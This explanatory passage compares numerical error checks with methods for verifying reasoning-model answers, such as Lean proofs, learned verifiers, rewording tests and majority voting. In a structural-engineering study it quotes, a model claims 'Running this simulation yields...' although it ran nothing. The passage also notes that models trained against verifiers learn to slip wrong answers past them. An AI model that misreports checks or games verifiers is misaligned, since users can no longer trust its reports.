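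UC Davis' *Lecture 10* describes a check that is close to a residual. A program outputs a matrix $S$ as the product of two $n$-by-$n$ matrices $A$ and $B$. The checker picks a random vector $r$ and compares $Sr$ with $A(Br)$. This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, while computing the product by the school method takes $n^3$. If $S$ is wrong, then $S - AB$ has a non-zero entry in some column $j$. Once the other entries of $r$ are fixed, at most one value of the $j$-th entry makes $Sr$ equal $A(Br)$. If each entry is set to 0 or 1 by a coin flip, a wrong product therefore passes at most half the time, and it passes twenty independent trials less than once in a million. For $n = 1000$, twenty trials take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

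Kompella and Adleman's checker is for modular exponentiation, the calculation behind RSA encryption, which finds the remainder when $a^b$ is divided by $m$. It relies on the identity $a^b \cdot a^f = a^{b+f}$. Suppose a program returns 5 as the remainder when $3^4$ is divided by 7 (the right answer is 4). The checker picks a random exponent, say 2, and has the program compute the remainders for $3^2$ and $3^6$. If the program correctly returns 2 and 1, then $5 \times 2 = 10$ should also leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 3, so the program has made an error.

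A program that always returned 1 would pass this test, since $1 \times 1 = 1$. The checker therefore first computes some easy cases itself, such as squares, and works up from them to confirm that the program is right on most exponents. It then applies the identity to the answer in question. Checking whether repeated samples from a model agree involves no such independent computation.

In principle, a checker of this kind could query a reasoning model instead of a conventional program. But the definition assumes that the same input always gives the same output, so the operator would have to fix the model's random choices and ask each question in a fresh session. Someone also has to find a suitable identity for each problem, and most questions people ask language models don't have one.

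### Models that prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train the model to supply the evidence. After answering, the model has to convince a verifier, which here is a short program written by people and not a trained model. The verifier may ask several rounds of questions before it accepts or rejects. It must have a property called soundness: for every question $x$, every wrong answer $y$ and every possible prover $P$,

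$$\Pr[\text{verifier accepts } y \text{ after interacting with } P] \le s,$$

where $s$ is a small number called the soundness error. The bound holds even for a prover that has unlimited computing power and has read the verifier's code.

They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 84 and 30 it is 6. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here −1 and 3, because

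$$(-1)\times 84 + 3\times 30 = 6.$$

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 6, so it can't be larger than 6. The verifier only needs to confirm this sum and check that 6 divides both numbers. No wrong answer can pass both checks, so the soundness error is zero. For example, 12 fails because it doesn't divide 30, and 3 divides both numbers but fails because every sum of whole-number multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

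The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, working with numbers up to 10,000. A baseline version without proofs got 99.8% of answers right. After training on examples of accepted proofs, the model got 98.8% right but proved only 60.3% of its answers. Further training with a reward for each accepted proof raised that share to 78.3%. The best method instead included intermediate steps of the calculation in the training examples, and the model then got 98.6% of answers right and proved 96.0%.

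In the terms used for warning signals, the best model has a coverage of 96.0% and a selective risk of zero. The verifier rejected every wrong answer, along with the 2.6% of answers that were right but lacked a valid proof. Coverage is an average over the distribution of test questions and could fall sharply on other numbers, but the zero selective risk follows from a theorem and holds for any pair of numbers, however unlike the training data.

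The main limitation is that each task needs its own verifier and, with current training methods, its own model. In theory, interactive verifiers of this kind exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, which is a very large class. But the theory puts no limit on the prover's computing power, so a model may not be able to find a convincing proof even when one exists.

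### Proofs checked in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Unlike a verifier for one task, its checker works for any theorem that someone can state in the language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a relatively small program called the kernel does this checking.

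One such certificate is an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that Alpöge published the proof in Lean in November 2026, and that mathematicians rushed to check it with con-leche, Breitner's new checker. The check doesn't use the model's stated confidence, its internal activations or its record on other problems, so the proof would be just as valid if the model had put its chance of being right at 5%.

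Checking a long proof can still require a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of an independent checker, which had a different bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a minimal example. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean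 Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that by October, Lean came with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent and that the compiler and runtime work properly. An error would now have to get past several separately written programs.

A failed attempt is much less informative. If a model doesn't find a proof, the statement may be false, or it may be true and too hard for the model. Rigorous numerical software has the same limitation when it returns no bound.

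### A correct answer to a different question

Lean's reference manual warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. Xena gives the example of an attempt to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean would therefore accept a one-line "disproof of Fermat".

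A mistake in the other direction is harder to notice because it makes the theorem too easy to prove. If no number satisfies a statement's conditions, the statement is true whatever it concludes, and Lean will accept a proof of it that establishes nothing about the original problem.

Experts can usually spot such slips in a short statement. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines using Mathlib, Lean's carefully reviewed library. But a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The blogger hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof passed Lean's check, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

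Sometimes the mismatch is easy to see. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed it did, according to Xena. For example, the Lean code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, proves only a corollary.

Even when the theorem is right, the check may not cover the written argument. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compare the two versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", and show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the prose proof. This matters much more to someone studying the prose proof to learn why the formal theorem is true than to someone who only wants to know whether it is. Bastounis et al. also prove that no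 program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so someone has to judge whether a translation is faithful.

Test suites have the same gap. A suite for a sorting program might check that the output is in order but not that it contains the original items. A program that always returns an empty list would then pass every test.

Engineering calculations show how much running code helps and where it stops helping. In *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (July 2026), Jeon, Lee and colleagues built a system that estimates the probability that a structure will fail. Language models turn the user's description into a formal problem, choose a method and write code that calls a tested solver. An ordinary program runs the code, so the final number always comes from a real calculation. They compared the system with Gemma 4, one of the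 models it uses, answering directly without tools.

On twenty problems, the median error in the failure probability was 3.8% for the framework and 76.6% for the direct answers. The error exceeded 50% on two problems for the framework and on twelve for the direct answers. In a direct answer about a buckling column, the model wrote "Running this simulation yields the following approximate values", although it had no way to run anything. Its estimate was too high by a factor of about 8.7. The model's reasoning mode was off, so the 76.6% is weak evidence of how a reasoning model would do. But the invented simulation shows why a description of a check can't be trusted without a record of the check itself.

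The framework's code ran successfully in all twenty cases, including those where its answer was badly wrong. For a bridge girder, it gave a failure probability of 0.0012, while the reference value was 19 times higher, at 0.023. The direct answer was closer. The solver worked correctly, but the framework had selected a method that replaces the curved boundary between safety and failure with a flat one, and for this girder the curvature mattered. Successful execution ruled out an invented number but did not reveal that the method was wrong.

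### Verifiers that are themselves models

Most questions have no formal statement, test suite or known identity, so developers often train a second model to judge the first one's answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes the output of such a learned verifier as a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. This estimate can be wrong, so it is another warning signal rather than a certificate.

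Two error rates describe a verifier. The false-reject rate $\alpha$ is the share of right answers that it rejects, and the false-accept rate $\beta$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the first model is right with probability $p$, the whole system has

$$\text{coverage} = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\beta, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{(1-p)\beta}{p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\beta}.$$

The table uses invented rates for a fairly good verifier, one that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones.

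| Model's accuracy | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 33.3% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 84.6% |

The verifier is the same in every row, but it is least useful on the hardest questions, where a warning is most needed. When the model is right only 1% of the time, most of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong. Reducing the selective risk to 5% in that row would require a false-accept rate of about 1 in 2,000. With a sound verifier, $\beta$ is zero (or negligible), so the risk stays at zero in every row and only the coverage falls as the questions get harder.

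Retrying until the verifier accepts makes it more likely that a wrong answer gets through. If the model can never solve a question and the verifier has an independent 5% chance of accepting each wrong answer, it will accept one after twenty attempts on average. The false-accept rate may also rise in use, because a model trained to get its answers past a verifier will tend to learn which wrong answers the verifier misses.

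Some verifiers grade each step of a chain of thought instead of the final answer. This can locate an error, but the chance of a false rejection grows with the length of the chain. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently, a flawless chain of twenty steps passes only $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, of the time. A more lenient grader would pass more sound chains but also more faulty ones. *Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the assumptions behind an answer. A language model lists what a solution would have to assume, marks which assumptions the question supports, then answers using only those. The paper proves that no unsupported assumption can affect the answer if the marking is perfect. But a prompted language model does the marking, so its error rates limit the system.

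Under strong assumptions, a verifier can be trained never to accept a faulty chain of reasoning. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) starts from a finite list of candidate verifiers, at least one of which is perfect. Training removes every candidate that rejects a known correct proof, and a chain is then accepted only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The perfect verifier is never removed, so no faulty chain is accepted. However, the number of examples the theorem requires grows in proportion to the length of the list, and a verifier with just 100 on-off settings has $2^{100}$ possible versions. There is also no guarantee that any settings of a real neural network would make it a perfect verifier.

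### Right for a nearby question

Backward error is the smallest change to a problem that would make a given answer exactly right. It is a less strict standard than marking the answer right or wrong. Applying it to a language model means finding the question that the model's answer does solve and judging how far that question is from the one the user asked.

This check works well when the question contains measurements. Suppose a model gives the side of a square 2.00-hectare plot as 141.4 metres. That is the exact answer for an area of 1.9994 hectares. If the survey was accurate only to 0.01 hectares, no one could expect a better answer.

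Judging an answer by the nearby question it solves works poorly when the data are exact. If a model says that 17 × 24 is 391, its answer is right for 17 × 23. The two questions differ by only one digit, but the answer is still wrong, and the user needs the exact product. The nearby question helps diagnose the error, because it suggests that the model misread or miscopied a number. Questions in words may not even have a natural measure of distance, since adding "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning.

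The idea is more useful for formal proofs, even without a measure of distance. The Lean code for the paper on Lech's conjecture completely answers a narrower question, and a mathematician can state exactly what the corollary leaves out. For any certified answer, a developer could show the formal statement that the software checked next to the user's own wording. The user would then only have to judge the difference between them.

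The flat-boundary method in the structural study is designed to solve a nearby problem, in which the boundary is flat. Flattening the boundary changed the buckling column's failure probability only from 0.0040 to 0.0039, but it made the bridge girder's 19 times too small. Knowing that an answer is right for a nearby question is therefore reassuring only if both questions have nearly the same answer.

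## Can sensitivity to small changes in a question serve as a condition number?

A condition number measures how far apart the answers to two nearby problems can be. Software for linear systems can estimate it from the matrix. With a language model, a user can instead change the question slightly, ask again and see whether the answer changes. A large change in the answer might serve as a warning.

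The answer can change because the problem is sensitive, or ill-conditioned, as with the nearly parallel lines. It can also change because the method is unstable, meaning it adds avoidable errors, as the school formula for quadratic equations does. Most experiments with language models measure stability, so their results describe the model more than the question.

### Rounding inside the network

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its layers transform these numbers, and the last layer produces a vector from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token. This calculation is a function $f$, so one can nudge its input $x$ by a small distance $\epsilon$ in a direction $v$ and measure how far the output moves:

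$$D(\epsilon, v) = \frac{\|f(x+\epsilon v) - f(x)\|}{\epsilon}.$$

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, call the limit of this ratio, as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, the absolute directional condition number. It is directional because it measures sensitivity in one direction rather than in the worst one, and absolute because it compares raw changes rather than percentages. A value of 600 means the output moves 600 times as far as the input.

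They changed the inputs of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B in a series of tiny steps, using prompts from two datasets, and computed the slope between consecutive steps. The average slope ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million, but the median was zero in every case.

Rounding explains the contrast. A computer can store only certain numbers, with gaps between them. A nudge smaller than the gap is rounded away, so the output stays exactly the same. A slightly larger nudge moves some number to the next storable value, and later layers can amplify the difference. The resulting jump is small, since the maximum drift over a series of steps was between 0.0001 and 0.015, but dividing it by the tiny size of the nudge gives a very large slope.

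Islam and colleagues distinguish three regimes by the size of the nudge. In the constant regime, nudges are rounded away. In the chaotic regime, rounding errors dominate, and nudging the input in any direction moves the output about equally far. In the signal-dominated regime, which includes nudges of around 0.1, how far the output moves depends on the direction of the nudge, as it should for a smooth function. Switching to 16-bit or 64-bit numbers changes the nudge sizes at which the regimes begin but doesn't remove the regimes.

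The largest measured slopes therefore reflect rounding error rather than the function that the network would compute without rounding. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the steepest possible slope of that function was about 615, but a single measurement gave more than 900. When Islam and colleagues added tiny random noise and averaged ten runs, the estimate fell to about 600.

Rounding can still change an answer if two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues shifted the embedding of a prompt until its two most likely next tokens had nearly equal scores, then tested a fine grid of points around it, none more than $10^{-8}$ away along either axis. The winning token differed between neighbouring points about 16% of the time, and one grid split into 861 separate regions. Nudging the embedding mattered much less on ordinary prompts. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap between the top two scores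 barely changed over a series of steps, with the smallest gap equal to the average to four digits. A near-tie is also visible in the token probabilities, without nudging the embedding.

Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, derive condition numbers for the parts of a network. For example, many models use a layer called RMSNorm to rescale a vector to a standard length. Changing each of its inputs by at most 1% changes each output by at most about 2%. Results like this help engineers decide where they can safely use low-precision arithmetic. But the "exact solution" here is whatever the network would output without rounding errors, whether or not it is true. If a model would answer "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France, a small condition number means only that rounding is unlikely to change that answer.

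Somewhat larger nudges do carry information about mistakes. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the places in a chain of thought where a model goes wrong. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B tracks football players who swap positions and wrongly concludes that Claire is now "left" midfielder. Sensitivity to a small nudge to the embeddings identified this mistake, while low token probability would have flagged a harmless "At" at the start of a later sentence. The nudge lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696 but barely changed that of "At", which went from 0.252 to 0.248. The probability of "At" was low because "After" and "Now" would have done equally well.

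They then took 300 mathematics responses from Llama-3.1-8B that contained an error and flagged the most sensitive 10% of steps in each. Their best method shifts all the embeddings slightly in the direction that makes the response less likely. The flagged steps included the first wrong one in 45% of responses, compared with 19% when they flagged steps by token probability. On 100 GPT-OSS-20B responses to hard science questions, the figures were 32% and 21%. The method takes about 0.3 seconds for a response that takes 13 seconds to generate.

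However, the method is seriously limited as a warning signal because it ranks the steps within one response, and Wen and colleagues caution that scores from different questions may not be comparable. It can suggest where to look once someone suspects an error, but a user can't rely on one threshold for all questions. It also works poorly on false facts, which a model can recall as steadily as true ones. On celebrity biographies, its AUROC was 0.58 to 0.68, while a method that compares repeated samples scored 0.78 to 0.89.

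### Errors that grow along a chain

In a chain of thought, each step builds on earlier ones, so a small early error can grow into a large one by the end. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on this growth. It treats the output of each step as a vector, so that the size of an error can be measured.

Let $e_t$ be the error that the model makes at step $t$ when all the earlier steps are correct, and $\hat{e}_t$ the error when it builds on its own earlier steps. The Jacobian $J_i^{(t)}$ is a matrix of derivatives that describes how the output of step $t$ responds to a small change in step $i$. To a first approximation,

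$$\hat{e}_t \approx e_t + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} J_i^{(t)}\,\hat{e}_i.$$

The total error at a step is its own new error plus whatever it inherits. Applying the formula repeatedly expresses the final error in terms of the new errors alone. For three steps,

$$\hat{e}_3 \approx e_3 + J_2^{(3)} e_2 + \bigl(J_1^{(3)} + J_2^{(3)} J_1^{(2)}\bigr)\, e_1.$$

The error from step 1 reaches step 3 both directly and through step 2. Replacing each matrix with its norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, gives an upper limit on the growth. Li and colleagues write $\rho_t$ for the resulting multiplier on the error from step $t$. To calculate it, they multiply the norms along each path from step $t$ to the final step, then add up the products. If every norm is 2, the multiplier on the first error is 2 at step 2, 6 at step 3 and 18 at step 4. It triples with each further step, passing 13,000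 by step 10. But if each step depends only on the one before it, with a norm of 0.5, the first error shrinks to about 0.2% of its size by step 10.

The final result compares the model's average loss, a penalty for errors in the last step, when it builds on its own steps and when it receives the correct ones:

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; C_1 \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \rho_t\,\varepsilon_t \;+\; \frac{C_1 C_2}{2}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \rho_t \Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} r_i\Bigr)^2.$$

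Here $T$ is the number of steps, and $\varepsilon_t$ and $r_t$ are the largest sizes that $e_t$ and $\hat{e}_t$ reach on any input. $C_1$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the output. The last term covers what the first approximation leaves out, and $C_2$ bounds how fast the Jacobians change. The first term has the same form as the rule for linear systems, in which a condition number multiplies a measure of the error the solver introduced.

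Li and colleagues trained three small language models to find shortest paths in a graph step by step, then compared the bound with the real gap. The table shows the results for five steps.

| Model | Real gap | Bound | Bound divided by gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.83 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Llama-1B | 1.84 | 4,300,000 | 2,300,000 |
| Gemma-2B | 2.11 | 320,000 | 150,000 |

The reported ratio is around 8 for Qwen-1.5B and around 100,000 to 1,000,000 for Gemma-2B and Llama-1B. The main cause of the difference is $C_2$, which is about 6 for Qwen-1.5B but over 1,000 for Gemma-2B and over 3,000 for Llama-1B.

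A bound of 4.3 million on a gap of 1.84 is useless as a warning because it would flag every question. Unlike the wide bounds of interval arithmetic, this one comes with no procedure for narrowing it. A user also couldn't divide the bound by the typical ratio of bound to gap, as Simpson's rule divides by 15, because for Llama-1B that ratio grows from 62,000 at two steps to 2.3 million at five.

Even a tight version of the bound wouldn't warn about individual questions. The norms and errors in the formula are maxima over all inputs, so every question with the same number of steps gets the same bound, and a signal that never varies has an AUROC of 0.5. Computing $\varepsilon_t$ also requires the correct steps, which nobody has for a new question. Li and colleagues estimate the maxima from a dataset, and an input outside it could exceed them.

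The bound is more useful to someone training a model. Li and colleagues trained Llama-1B and Gemma-2B with three methods, and for both models, the method with the lowest bound also had the smallest real gap. Their own method, which shortens the chains and stores the model's weights with fewer bits during training, raised accuracy by an average of 3.5% across seven tasks.

Those experiments also show why amplification alone is a poor guide to accuracy. On the shortest-path task, storing Qwen-1.5B's weights with one bit each gave a lower total amplification factor than storing them with four bits (144 compared with 167). But the one-bit model's new errors were about twice as large, and it was less accurate (69.6% compared with 80.3%).

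### Rewording the question

Most users can't see a model's embeddings or Jacobians, but they can rephrase a question. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, had a language model write seven versions of each problem with the same meaning and compared the answers in pairs. Seven answers make 21 pairs. Perturbation inconsistency is the share of pairs that fail to agree:

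$$\text{inconsistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{pairs with the same answer}}{21}.$$

It is 0 if all seven answers are the same and 1 if no two are. A missing answer never counts as agreeing with anything.

One of their problems gives an equation for a complex number $z$ and five options for the value of $z + 6/z$. Qwen3-8B correctly chose E for the original wording. The table shows its answers to the seven rewordings.

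| Change to the problem | Answer |
|---|---|
| Synonyms in the text | E |
| Conditions in a different order | A |
| Equivalent mathematical notation | E |
| Outline with headings | A |
| Dialogue between two people | none |
| Options in a table | A |
| Translation into Chinese | none |

The two Es make one matching pair and the three As make three, so 4 of the 21 pairs agree and the inconsistency is 17/21, or 0.81. This high inconsistency is a false alarm about the original answer, which was correct, but it accurately indicates that the problem is difficult, since six of the eight models in the study got it wrong.

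Bao and colleagues set out to predict a problem's difficulty, which they defined as the share of other models that fail on it. For each signal, they measured the correlation between its ranking of problems and the ranking by difficulty, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They used 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, E2H-AMC and HARP.

| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP |
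|---|---|---|
| Perturbation inconsistency | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| Semantic entropy (the spread of answers to the same wording) | 0.508 | 0.509 |
| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 |
| Average token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 |

Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Rewording is clearly a better guide to difficulty than token entropy, with about twice the correlation. But solution length does nearly as well as rewording on one collection and better on the other, and it needs only the original answer, whereas rewording takes seven more runs. The correlation for rewording also fell to between 0.24 and 0.48 on tests of reading, logic and general knowledge.

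A problem that is hard for other models may still be within a given model's competence. Even among problems the model got right, inconsistency correlated with difficulty at 0.49. This makes inconsistency useful for grading a set of problems by difficulty, but it also means that many correct answers have high inconsistency scores. The measure of difficulty is also rough. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' rankings of the HARP problems correlated at only 0.52.

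Bao and colleagues also tried using inconsistency to decide when to send a question from a small model to GPT-5.5. Sending questions of medium difficulty helped most, since the small models can handle the easy ones and the strongest models often fail on the hardest. The team therefore sent questions with moderate inconsistency. When they could send up to about 20% of questions, Phi-4's accuracy rose to 76.4%, compared with 72.1% when they chose questions at random. For Qwen3-8B, the advantage over random choice was 0.3 points, less than one question out of the 280 in the test.

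Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, directly tested rewording as a predictor of correctness, using 16 models and six benchmarks. The AUROC for rewording ranged from 0.55 on high-school statistics to 0.84 on simple arithmetic problems. On every benchmark, it was 0.01 to 0.03 lower than the AUROC for repeated samples of the original wording. One possible reason is that a language model usually does the rewording and sometimes accidentally changes the question's meaning, which makes the answers differ.

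Wu and colleagues had more success when they left the question unchanged and put an irrelevant sentence before it, such as "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." They compared 30 answers to the original with 30 answers to versions with an added sentence. This gave a higher AUROC than repeated sampling on all six benchmarks, by between 0.015 and 0.08. On arithmetic, it rose from 0.861 to 0.917. They left out most of the slower, heavier reasoning models because of the compute required, so the size of the gain for reasoning models is uncertain.

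### No distance to divide by

A condition number compares the change in a solution with the change in the data, and rewording a question gives no measure of either. Multiple-choice options A and E are different but have no distance between them, so a measure of inconsistency can only count disagreements. Even if the answers are numbers, a disagreement between 16 and 17 counts the same as one between 16 and 4,000.

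The size of the change to the question is equally unclear. Adjusting the spacing in an equation and translating the whole problem into Chinese each count as one rewording, so the score depends on which rewordings someone chooses. In the example with the complex number, the versions with synonyms and equivalent notation all lead to the right answer, while those with reordered conditions, an outline and a table all lead to the same wrong one. Either set alone would give an inconsistency of zero.

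Some apparently harmless changes are also riskier than others. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports that ordinary paraphrases barely affected a model's estimates, but reordering the same evidence affected them more. An average over several rewordings hides such differences.

Nudging the embeddings gives the input change a definite size, but the final answer is still a choice from a list of tokens. If the model always picks the most likely token, its answer stays the same until two tokens tie, then switches abruptly. The slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the switch, where it is infinite. Islam and colleagues avoid this by measuring the vector before the model chooses a token, and Wen and colleagues by measuring probabilities, but neither quantity is the answer that the user receives.

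Without a ratio, there is no error bound. There is no residual by which to multiply an inconsistency of 0.81, so it can only be interpreted using past results on similar questions.

### Changing the numbers

Changing the numbers in a word problem is the closest match to changing the data of an equation. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated such changes in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. In one original problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the answer is the total, 72. In the new version, she sold clips to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May, so the answer is 36.

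The problem is very well-conditioned because the total is proportional to the April figure. Changing that figure by 1% changes the answer by exactly 1%. If a model solves the original but fails on the new version, the model's method is at fault.

Barker and colleagues changed the numbers in problems that GPT-OSS-120B had answered correctly and kept the versions that passed a series of automatic checks. On 732 altered problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, GPT-OSS-120B got 87.8% right, DeepSeek-R1 (the 70-billion-parameter version) 80.6% and Gemma4 74.2%. These are drops of 12 to 26 points from a perfect score. On two collections of shorter, more regular problems, the drops were 0 to 3.4 points.

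The 12-point drop for GPT-OSS-120B is the most meaningful, because that model had solved all of the original problems. The other two models had solved only 81 to 83% of the wider GSM8K sample, so some of their errors may be on problems they couldn't solve even in their original form. Some altered problems may also be faulty, because the automatic checks can't prove that the new wording matches the new answer.

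Changing the numbers in a question works as a test of a model but not as a warning for a user. The answer should change too, and a user who doesn't know the right answer to either version can't tell whether it changed by the right amount. Barker and colleagues could tell because they had extracted a formula for each problem and recomputed the answer. A user with a reliable formula could check the original answer directly.

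### Stable wrong answers

Even a perfect measure of sensitivity would miss a confident error, because a model that makes the same mistake under every wording has an inconsistency of zero. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* points out more generally that a constant output would look perfectly stable.

Wu and colleagues found such errors by plotting each question's average accuracy against the average stability of its answers. Some questions had low accuracy and high stability, which they interpret as misconceptions that many models share. High-school statistics had a significant cluster of these questions and was also the benchmark on which their method did worst, with an AUROC of 0.597.

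Bao and colleagues give an example in which the inconsistency is zero for a different reason. Qwen3-8B got an easy square-root problem wrong, then answered all seven rewordings correctly. The measure compares only the answers to the rewordings, so it missed the error in the original answer. Including the original answer in the comparison would have exposed the disagreement, but this wouldn't help if the model had given the same wrong answer to all seven rewordings too.

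Numerical software catches stable wrong answers by computing the residual, the difference between the two sides of the equations when the answer is substituted in. A faulty solver that returned (0, 0) for every pair of equations would look perfectly stable, but its residual would be as large as the right-hand side. Rewording a question doesn't check the answer against the question in this way, so it can't replace the residual.

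## Do longer reasoning and repeated sampling act like adaptive refinement?

Most questions people ask a reasoning model have no residual to check. Adaptive integration routines have the same problem, and a user can follow their procedure of adding computation, checking whether the answer settles, and then stopping or continuing. With a reasoning model, the added computation can be more samples or a longer chain of thought.

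Adaptive refinement works in quadrature because, for a smooth function, the finer estimate is closer to the true integral and its error shrinks at a known rate. Repeated sampling from a reasoning model also converges, but to the model's most frequent answer, which may be wrong.

### Voting and semantic entropy

The simplest way to use extra samples is majority voting, also called self-consistency. The software asks the model the same question $n$ times, keeps only the final answer from each reasoning chain, and returns the most common one. An answer's agreement is the fraction of samples that give it.

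Counting is easy when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters. It's harder when they are sentences, because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" should count as the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy for this case in 2023. A language model compares the sampled answers in pairs and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. If group $c$ holds a share $p_c$ of the samples, then

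$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

The entropy is zero if all $n$ answers have the same meaning, and $\ln n$ if no two do. If ten samples fall into groups of five, three, one and one by meaning, the entropy is 1.17, about halfway to the maximum of 2.30. A user might treat anything above 1 as a warning.

The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so the entropy is 1.17 whether the group of five or the group of three is right.

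### The part of the error that sampling can't reduce

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate what more samples can fix from what they can't. Let $p$ be the probability that a single sample ends in a particular answer, and let $c$ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. They measure the error of the agreement by its average squared distance from $c$, which works out as

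$$\text{error} = \underbrace{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}_{\text{sampling part}} + \underbrace{(p-c)^2}_{\text{model part}}.$$

The sampling part comes from estimating $p$ with a limited number of samples, and it halves when $n$ doubles. The model part is the gap between the model's true probability and the truth, and it doesn't depend on $n$.

Suppose 30% of samples for a question give the right answer, 50% give the same wrong answer, and the remaining 20% give other answers that never repeat. For the popular wrong answer, $p$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0, so the sampling part is $0.25/n$ and the model part is 0.25. The table shows both parts and the probability that each answer wins the vote, with ties broken at random.

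| Samples | Sampling part | Model part | Wrong answer wins | Right answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 76% | 24% |
| 40 | 0.006 | 0.25 | 92% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 98.8% | 1.2% |

With one sample, the user has a 30% chance of getting the right answer. With a vote over a hundred samples, the chance is about 1%. If the model had instead given the right answer 50% of the time and the wrong one 30%, the last two columns would swap, and voting would have raised accuracy from 50% to 98.8%. This is why voting helps so much when the right answer is already the model's most common answer. The user sees the same votes in both cases, so they can't tell which one applies.

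Agreement approaches 50% with more samples rather than rising, and 50% is low enough to make a careful user suspicious. If the software declines whenever the top answer has less than 60% of the votes, more samples help, because the wrong answer reaches 60% by luck about 38% of the time with ten samples but only about 3% of the time with a hundred. So it makes sense to consider how many samples are needed to estimate agreement well. But if the model gave the wrong answer 95% of the time, more samples would only confirm the high agreement on it.

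This resembles the spike that Simpson's rule misses, but the voting case is worse in one respect. A fine enough grid would have found the spike, because every point gives the value of the true function. But the votes all come from the same model, so even infinitely many would only reveal that model's most probable answer.

A better estimator has the same problem. Zhou and colleagues' method adds up the model's probabilities for the distinct chains it sampled instead of counting them, which makes the sampling part of the error shrink exponentially in most cases. On four mathematics datasets, it matched ordinary voting with at most half the samples. A second step discards answers with low total probability. In the example above, a cut-off of 0.4 would discard the right answer and keep the wrong one. The theorem supporting this step assumes a cut-off equal to the probability of the correct answer,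 and nobody knows that probability in advance.

### When to stop

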